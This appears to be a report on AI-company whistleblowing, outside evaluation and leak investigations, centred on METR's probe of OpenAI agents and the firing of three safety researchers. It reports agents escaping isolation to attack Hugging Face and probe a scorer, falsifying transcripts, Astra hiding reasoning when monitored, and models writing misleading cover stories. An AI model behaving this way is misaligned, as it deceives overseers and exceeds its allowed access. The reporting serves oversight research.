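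0.19 = *t* + 0.10 × (1 − *t*)

*t* = (0.19 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.10

The company learns that 10% of staff said "yes". But 90 of the 190 people with a recorded "yes" actually said "no", so a manager who obtained the list couldn't tell whether a particular person had complained.

Chassang and Christian Zehnder tested this method, which they call hard garbling, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2019). In laboratory games, participants could report misbehaviour but risked retaliation. The researchers compared hard garbling with direct questions and with randomised response, an older method in which a private coin toss or similar device tells some people to say "yes" whatever the truth is. Theory predicted that randomised response would work no better than asking directly, because frightened people can disobey the coin and say "no", a choice that hard garbling removes.

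Hard garbling produced more informative answers than direct questions. Randomised response also worked much better than predicted. Some participants made false accusations, which slightly distorted the results. The experiments support the basic idea, but laboratory participants don't risk their careers or millions of dollars in equity. Staff also have to trust that the software changes the answers and that nobody keeps the originals.

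The noise makes small surveys hard to interpret. If 100 people from a large workforce answer and 19 are recorded as "yes", the 95% range for the true rate is about 1.5% to 18.5%.

The method also can't reveal who saw the problem, what happened or whether the accusation is true, and it works badly for a secret that few people know. Suppose three people out of 1,000 know about a concealed test result. The software adds about 100 false "yes" answers, and that number typically varies by about ten from one survey to the next, so three real answers couldn't be distinguished from the normal variation. The survey can show the board that fear or concealment is common, but the board still needs someone to describe the dangerous test.

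### What OpenAI let METR and Redwood see

Outside evaluators can learn details that a survey can't reveal by questioning staff and looking at evidence themselves, though only as far as the company allows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a task. Anthropic also shared a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of one of the company's risk reports.

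In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face. The investigation that followed was a more demanding test of this kind of access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

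OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another while they worked on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

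The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A company that relies on its agents' logs in later investigations may therefore have to check whether the logs are accurate.

OpenAI wrote its own report, based partly on the investigators' work. It had also given a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, about earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of its own infrastructure. The investigators, who were not OpenAI employees, did not check the claims in OpenAI's report or the talk. In their own report, they gave a second reading of the raw evidence on one part of the incident, including the agents' motives. Readers still had to rely on OpenAI for what happened before and after that part.

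OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine and publish. It approved seven questions and defined the dates the investigation covered. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the arrangement. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

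Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised these terms. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Others pointed out that the investigators could not query the main model and had to analyse many transcripts with a model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the main model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

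METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent. They would have published that mistake if OpenAI had kept to the original two days.

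The report is therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents did during the days it covered, but weak evidence of why OpenAI's training produced such agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

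### Where permission to talk ends

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so evaluators still depend on each company's terms.

Under terms that became public in October 2026, Anthropic's "employee-like access" for METR excludes model architectures and some other subjects, while OpenAI's pilot let the company redact some of what METR and Redwood could publish. An evaluator can't ask about a problem it never hears about, but when a finding is redacted, the evaluator still knows what is missing and can press the company to fix the problem.

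Architecture is especially hard to exclude because some designs may make a model's reasoning harder to follow. An Anthropic employee could presumably tell METR that monitoring had become less reliable, but if the cause was an architectural change, she might not be allowed to explain it. METR would then struggle to judge whether the proposed solution would work.

OpenAI employees have a similar difficulty. OpenAI (2026) protects staff who raise concerns but forbids them to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. A researcher may be unable to explain a danger without describing the secret method that causes it. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against staff who report in good faith to outside authorities, but it defines these as government bodies, so the promise does not cover reports to METR or Redwood. The same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties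 and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

Whether an employee may share information with an outside evaluator can also depend on which project the evaluator is working on. Greenblatt worked on the Hugging Face investigation for METR and also discussed a model-design proposal with Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed. An employee might reasonably think that someone OpenAI has given access to more than a thousand internal transcripts is also cleared to hear about a related safety problem, while the company might just as reasonably think it cleared him only for the transcripts.

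Written terms could remove some of this uncertainty by naming the people, subjects and channels that the company has approved, and a person who can quickly answer employees' questions. Companies could also borrow an idea from METR, which begins its report by stating whether OpenAI made any important redactions that the text doesn't disclose. Employees could have the right to tell an evaluator that an excluded subject is important to its conclusions, without describing the subject. The evaluator could then ask the company for access or tell the public that its assessment is incomplete.

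## Leaks to journalists and public resignations

An insider who fails to persuade managers or evaluators may talk to a journalist, or resign and explain why in public. The company doesn't control either route, but readers rarely see the underlying evidence. They have to judge an anonymous source by what the reporter tells them, and a named source by what that person feels free to say.

### From a tip to a published story

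A source may offer a document, a first-hand account or only a hint about where to look. The source and the reporter usually agree on terms first. "On the record" means the reporter may quote the source by name. "On background" usually means the reporter may publish the information but may describe the source only in agreed words, such as "a current employee". The reporter does not publish off-the-record information but may look for someone else to confirm it. People use these terms loosely, so a source and a reporter can easily misunderstand what they have agreed to.

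The reporter then has to find out how the source knows. Someone who was in the meeting is a better source than someone who heard about it from a colleague. Reporters also compare the account with documents, public statements and, if they can, the product itself. The Associated Press allows anonymous sources only for information, not opinion or speculation, and only if the information is vital to the story and unavailable on the record. The source must also be reliable and in a position to know.

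A second source makes a claim more reliable only if that person learned it independently of the first. Suppose each source has a 10% chance of being wrong. If two people observed the same thing independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If both heard it from the same colleague, that chance is still about 10%, and finding 20 more people who heard it from her wouldn't lower it.

Before publication, the reporter normally sends the company the main claims and a deadline for responding. The company can confirm, deny or correct the claims, decline to comment, or ask the outlet to leave out a detail that would endanger someone. A reply that identifies a mistake is useful because others can check it, but readers learn very little from a statement that the company takes safety seriously, which it could make whether or not the story is true.

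Editors also withhold the source's name and identifying details, and sometimes technical information or the document itself. Readers can't tell whether the missing material would have strengthened or weakened the story.

### What "people familiar with the matter" means

"People familiar with the matter" means only that the reporter spoke to at least two people and believes they know about the subject. They could be employees, executives, lawyers, investors or business partners, and they may have seen the events or only heard about them. Readers also can't tell from the phrase what the sources want, or whether the company quietly approved the conversation.

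Anonymous claims are easier to check when they are specific. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) attributes its account of the 2023 break-in to "two people familiar with the incident", who asked for anonymity because the information was sensitive. According to them, the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technologies but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its AI. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could check that. Their explanation of why executives kept the incident from the public is harder to verify, because someone who attended the staff meeting knows what the executives said but not necessarily what they thought.

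Knowing who made each claim can also help readers judge a leak. In the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished, "people familiar with the matter" said that METR's access to OpenAI had caused friction inside the company. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, said he had worried that METR would get too little access. The anonymous claim is fairly believable because OpenAI and Korbak, who had opposite interests, both gave accounts that fit it.

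### The report on Astra's design

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that Astra used a technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less transparent. Broadly, the model does more of its reasoning in internal calculations and less in words that people can read.

*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the technique so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. They disputed how much the technique matters, but they seem to have conceded that Astra uses it. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and promised to publish more about the design later. He also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to such designs.

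Outside researchers mostly made their criticism conditional on the story being right, which was sensible because they could check little of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

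Within days OpenAI launched Astra and published a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) quotes passages in Spanish in which the company acknowledged that people were substantially less able to monitor Astra's written reasoning than that of earlier models. In one test, the model wrote less of its reasoning after being told that someone was monitoring it. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, also cites an OpenAI blog post in which the company said its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased".

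OpenAI confirmed the most important practical claim in less than a week. The published results show that monitoring became harder, but they don't prove that the new design was responsible, since training can also change how a model writes out its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* treats the design change as a fact, but says only that it "may" make the reasoning less transparent.

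Regulators may eventually be able to check more. Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office.

It's also unclear how much of a secret the leak revealed. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old*, a post on a personal blog, argues that the method had been published years earlier. Even if that is true, competitors may not have known that OpenAI had made it work in a leading model. OpenAI later investigated the leak, and the three researchers it dismissed deny being the source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

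Later coverage introduced another error. Infobae attributes to Pachocki the remark that the technique could be the worst development for AI safety so far, which would be an odd thing to say about a report he had just called confused. Tech Brew quotes nearly the same words, apparently from the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Anyone who read only the Infobae article would have thought that OpenAI's chief scientist had condemned his own model.

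### The report on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios published a broader story, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. They said that in some tests the models had been difficult or even impossible to control, and had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" explanations for the people monitoring them. Some staff wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

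Part of the Axios sources' account matches what was already public. Two months earlier, OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had safety concerns. According to 444's *Az Open AI biztonsági okok miatt nem meri közzétenni a Chat GPT* (2026), which cites the New York Times, the model tended to mislead users about what it was doing and to do more than they had asked. OpenAI had therefore already judged at least one finished model unfit for release, for reasons similar to those the Axios sources gave.

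But the most alarming claims are hard to check. Mills doesn't name the models she says were "difficult, if not impossible" to control, describe the tests or say how often the models failed them. Her phrase could describe anything from a model that once got past a weak barrier to one that nobody could stop. Her examples of mathematical breakthroughs show that unreleased models are powerful, but not that they are uncontrollable.

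More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it doesn't show how many employees agree with them. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, 25 people would be 0.25% of the staff, and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Some of the sources also worked outside the companies. But the sources disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem, which makes it less likely that they were all repeating the same prepared message.

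Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. This shows what those employees expect, but it is a prediction about other people's choices, which is partly why the Associated Press has a rule against anonymous opinion. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios story includes no response from executives to the allegation.

OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the comments Axios published, neither spokesperson disputed the central claim. This is only weak confirmation, because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

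The Astra story was easier to check mainly because OpenAI released the model and published test results. Checking the Axios story would require internal test records, an evaluator with access or witnesses willing to answer questions. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, said that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. If the employees testified, lawmakers could at least ask which models and tests they meant.

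### Resigning by name

When an insider resigns publicly, readers know who is speaking, but the claims may still be vague. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two resignations from February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a letter to colleagues warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't say which actions. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and published an essay in the New York Times about the company's advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate its users.

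Jacob Coxon's resignation that September reached far more people. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reported that his resignation post had more than 170 million views.

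The researcher called both companies' safety work inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but he didn't call it fake, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In an Axios interview the day after he resigned, reported in the earlier *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later.

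| Person | Main claim | Specific event described? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Acting on one's values is hard, and the world is in danger | No | His role and that he left |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI's advertising strategy could lead to manipulation of users | Yes, a business plan | The advertisements and, over time, their effects |
| Jacob Coxon | Both companies are racing irresponsibly, and their staff fear extinction | Mostly no | What other staff say they believe |

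Hitzig's claim is the easiest to check because it concerns a product the public uses. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave some support to Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs when he publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. This confirms that a senior colleague shares the fear, but the fear could still be mistaken. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* also quotes Coxon as writing that many executives sound sensible in the press but express fear privately. He gave no names, so outsiders can't verify this.

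Suchir Balaji's criticism was easier for outsiders to assess, because lawyers and economists could examine his argument without seeing OpenAI's internal documents. He left OpenAI in August 2024 after almost four years as a researcher, and in October he told the New York Times that the company had broken copyright law by training on other people's work. In a public essay, he argued that this probably wasn't fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, because the resulting products could compete with the originals. OpenAI said that fair use protected its training on publicly available data. Balaji died in November 2024, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide.

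### Motives, stated and alleged

Insiders who give their names mostly cite safety or conscience. Sharma wrote about values, and Hitzig had "deep reservations" about the company's direction. Coxon also stated policy aims. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he wanted companies to coordinate and thought even a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary.

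Critics suspected that Coxon's public resignation was part of a campaign. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), a partisan account, lists some of their evidence: three advocates of stricter AI policy reposted his announcement within 15 minutes, and in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a philanthropist who funds AI safety advocacy. One commentator on X alleged a well-funded operation to help Democrats regulate AI. When a television interviewer asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, he answered "Not at all".

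*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) also alleges an organised media strategy, but accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) describes him as "totally unaware" of what would follow. The scholarship suggests that Coxon was concerned about AI before he worked at either company, which counts against the story of a programmer who suddenly became alarmed. The quick reposts are much weaker evidence, because people who follow the same subject often react to the same news within minutes. Neither the scholarship nor the reposts show that his claims are false, as Townhall partly concedes.

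In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues instead that when insiders warn of extinction, they also present their own work as supremely important and worthy of enormous investment. This accusation fits an executive raising money better than someone who quits. Coxon told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. One commentator quoted by Townhall claims he was there for less than two months, but he would still have left before vesting. He did keep equity in OpenAI, so he still has a financial interest in the industry. It's hard to say whether his warning helps or hurts that interest, since it could attract investors or bring regulation that costs them money.

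None of these people says they acted to help a rival, though few would admit it if they had. Coxon says rivalry influences the companies, and told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help to justify moving faster.

An anonymous source's motives are even harder to assess. Someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. *AI #191*, by thezvi, calls the bill weaker than a competing proposal. The leaker may have wanted a stronger law, but could also have had another reason. Motive matters most when readers have to take the source's word for something, or when the source may have deliberately left out facts.

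### Anonymity and credibility

A name lets people check where someone worked, what they could have seen and what they might gain. Journalists can also ask a named source follow-up questions. Coxon admitted in an interview that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, which made his original accusation much easier to interpret. An anonymous source answers only the reporter's questions, and readers see only the answers the reporter publishes.

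But former employees who speak under their own names often leave out the evidence, because they are still bound by confidentiality agreements and a company can easily identify anyone who breaks one in a signed article. This may help explain why Sharma and Coxon spoke mostly in general terms, while the more specific claim about Astra's design came from a leak. After a famous resignation, millions of people can therefore be convinced that an insider is worried without learning much about what happened inside the company.

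Reporters can make an anonymous claim more credible by describing the source more precisely, but this also makes the source easier to identify. "An OpenAI employee" could be any of several thousand people, while "a researcher who ran the safety tests on this model" might be one of 12, all known to the company. Documents and published test results can support a claim without a more precise description of the source, as Astra's system card did, because readers can then rely less on who the source was.

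## Leak investigations, dismissals and other costs to insiders

OpenAI began looking for the source of The Information's story about Astra within weeks of its publication on 1 September 2026. The model's design was already a political issue. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to Sam Altman about reports that changes at OpenAI had made Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception". At the end of the investigation, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who still disagree with the company about why they were fired.

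### From the Astra story to the dismissals

All three had argued for models whose reasoning people can read. Balesni and Korbak had led the 2025 paper on monitorability, which Wang co-authored and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed. At OpenAI they warned colleagues about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

In September an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security investigators called in several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. Hindustan Times reports that a week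 later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and that he learned only then that the other two had also been fired.

The dismissals became public on 1 October. OpenAI didn't name the researchers at first, but it said that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

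After a week of silence, the three researchers published a letter on 8 October to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had acted within the company's working norms. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to keep its models monitorable and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside safety experts. They also asked for written rules on such contacts "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by the commentator Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

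OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They agreed that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

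Most of the detail about phones and Signal became public only on 23 October, when the Wall Street Journal published its longer account. Six days later, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent Altman 11 sets of questions, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, and no reply is publicly known.

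No lawsuit by the researchers has been reported. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition, not retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A court could still order the company to produce records that show how it treated internal warnings.

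### Two accounts of the same dismissals

Each researcher describes a different explanation from OpenAI.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak believed he was following them. He thinks OpenAI really fired him for spending months warning about the loss of monitorability.

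Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The letter, as Financial Express quotes it, says he checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. It also says board members and executives supported his work.

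Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before the dismissals, but nobody did. She says her phone showed the executive's messages alongside her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive immediately and didn't share the contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to.

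| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Can outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff use Signal with Greenblatt? | Yes, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | Yes, and the company hadn't approved Signal, but this wasn't the only reason | Both sides agree |
| Did they share confidential information outside OpenAI? | No, never | They mishandled sensitive information and broke policies more than once | Not without the messages and internal records |
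| Did senior people know about the outside contacts? | Yes, including board members and executives | No public answer | Those people could confirm it |
| Was there a breach beyond the letter? | OpenAI has described no such breach to them in writing | Yes | No |
| Did OpenAI fire them for their safety work? | Yes | No | No |

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the misconduct went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This further misconduct matters most, and it could be a serious disclosure to someone else or a technical violation that harmed nobody. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source, and Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to reporters. If all four are telling the truth, OpenAI looked for a leaker and instead found other conduct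 that it considered a reason for dismissal.

OpenAI has fair reasons to say little in public. A full explanation could reveal the secrets it wants to protect, and most employers keep personnel matters private. But those reasons don't explain why it gave the researchers nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly, which would have revealed nothing to competitors. Still, a company that expects a lawsuit may write as little as possible, even when it acted for good reasons.

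Later coverage has already become less precise about one of the agreed facts. Constantin writes that OpenAI found disappearing messages in the researchers' chats with Greenblatt, implying that this applied to all three researchers, but the Journal reports it only of "some". Wang's explanation doesn't involve Signal.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two safety researchers on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a report that the company fired them for "allegedly leaking information". Little else is public about Izmailov's case.

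In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with board members after a serious incident. He had also declined to sign the November 2023 letter in which about 95% of employees demanded the board's resignation after it removed Altman. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI gave the leak as the official reason for firing him but also told him that the memo was why it fired him rather than just warning him. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, which summarises the interview, notes that this is only his side and that OpenAI hadn't responded more than a week later. In July 2024 the company told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

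The two leak cases differ in how specific OpenAI was about what had been leaked. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which document he had leaked, so he could describe it and argue that it was harmless. Zvi suggests that this made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. If a company gives a specific reason, the public can judge whether the punishment was fair, so the company may learn to give vaguer reasons.

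The third case involved an internal objection rather than a leak. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy, the month before. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, partly because she doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. These facts don't establish whether OpenAI punished her for her objection, acted on a genuine complaint or did both.

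### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employer rarely writes down that it fired someone for criticising it, so investigators have to infer the motive, usually from the timing of the dismissal, changes in the employer's explanation and how it treated others who broke the same rule.

The timing is weak evidence. The three researchers lost their jobs a month after the Astra story, but OpenAI had also just investigated the leak, and either could explain the date. Their reputation as critics is also ambiguous evidence, because even a fair investigation could catch mostly critics. A leak about hidden reasoning naturally leads investigators to people who work on it. Safety researchers also talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more chances to break a rule about outside contacts.

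But an employer that wants to get rid of a critic can often find a violation. If Signal is as common in Silicon Valley as Korbak says, many employees may have broken the same policy without consequences. The company could then describe the violation accurately and still hide the real reason for the dismissal, because it would have ignored the same violation by someone else.

How suspicious the firings look depends heavily on the comparison, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 200 employees had used disappearing messages with outsiders, and 20 of them were prominent critics. If the company picked three of the 200 to fire at random, the chance that all three would be critics is about 1 in 1,150, so firing three critics would look very suspicious.

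But suppose investigators had good grounds to question only ten people, because only those ten knew the leaked information, and six of the ten were critics. If three of the ten were picked at random, the chance that all three were critics would be 1 in 6, so the result could easily be a coincidence. The three should be compared with people who had similar access and did similar things, and only OpenAI knows who those people are.

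The Journal reports that OpenAI questioned other employees besides the three. Those employees' cases would probably be more informative than any public statement. If some of them had shared similar material over Signal and kept their jobs, and had not criticised the company, the researchers' account would become much more plausible. OpenAI's account would become much more plausible if it had previously fired employees for the same conduct even though they had not criticised it.

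Public evidence counts against the claim that OpenAI retaliated against the researchers simply for criticizing it. According to their letter, as reported in NDTV's *Fired For Prioritising Safety*, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. Nobody has reported that OpenAI dismissed the signatories as a group. Korbak had also posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company clearly tolerated a lot of criticism, but it may have been less tolerant of critics who also had close contacts outside the company, as Korbak and Balesni allege.

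### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 reported frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

In 82% of the cases in which the employee's name was known, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. Some reported moving to another industry or town to escape harassment.

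The 82% figure describes at most a few dozen named people, all involved in scandals large enough to make news, and relies on their own allegations. It doesn't measure the average whistleblower's risk of retaliation, because the sample leaves out people who reported a small problem that a manager quietly fixed. When the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 2010 about all kinds of wrongdoing, roughly a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. That share is probably a better guide to the risk of making an ordinary report, and 82% to the risk of publicly exposing a major scandal under one's own name.

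*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), a meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. It found that a whistleblower's circumstances, such as whether their supervisor supported them, predicted retaliation better than personal characteristics such as age. These correlations can't show that a supportive supervisor prevents retaliation, because employees who accuse someone popular may both get less support and face more retaliation.

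That finding may not apply well to leak investigations. Balesni says he had his managers' support, but a security team ran the investigation and may have given their approval little weight. A sympathetic supervisor can more easily protect an employee from an annoyed colleague than from the company's head of security.

Leading AI researchers are also better placed to find new work than most of the people in these studies. They are scarce, and some employers value the independence that got them into trouble, so they have options that an accountant who exposes a fraud seldom has. Todor Markov criticised OpenAI in court after moving to Anthropic. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

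High pay raises what researchers can lose, since they normally forfeit unvested shares if dismissed. Only a few companies have the computing power and internal models needed for some kinds of safety research, so a researcher rejected by two or three of them may have to abandon the work even if she can earn a good salary elsewhere. Immigration status adds pressure in the United States, where someone on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Contractors who test models and officials at nonprofits may have neither the researchers' money nor their fame.

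The studies also mostly concern fraud and other recognised wrongdoing. A fraud investigation can eventually show that the whistleblower was right. Someone who warns that a model's reasoning is becoming unreadable may never be vindicated so clearly, because the feared accident might not happen for years, or at all.

Insiders can be harmed in ways other than losing their jobs. If investigators ask for an employee's personal phone, refusing may look like an admission, while agreeing can expose private conversations with friends, doctors or lawyers. Wang also wrote that people at OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors internally to discredit us". Such rumours are too vague for the researchers to answer, or for colleagues who might hire or recommend them to evaluate.

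### Why companies investigate leaks

When a secret appears in the press, the company doesn't know who released it or what else that person took. The source could be a worried researcher or someone working for a competitor. If the company waited to establish the leaker's motive before investigating, it would have no way of finding spies.

The Astra story also concerned a method that competitors could use, and Pachocki worried that it might start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Anthropic said it withheld model architectures from METR because the risk of a leak was high.

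Outside evaluation depends on confidentiality too. If an evaluator's staff passed internal records to reporters, every AI company would have a good excuse to share less with evaluators. Enforcing the rules on contacts with evaluators can therefore help preserve those contacts, provided employees know the rules.

Investigators can't use disappearing messages to clear anyone once the messages are deleted. Companies also have to preserve records that may matter in a legal case, so their lawyers might take the disappearing-message setting more seriously than their engineers do. The Vanguard USA reports that California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena later that month. Some of Korbak's communications with Greenblatt were about the same attack. OpenAI has not publicly given record preservation as a reason for the dismissals, and nothing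 public suggests that the researchers deleted anything to obstruct the state's investigation.

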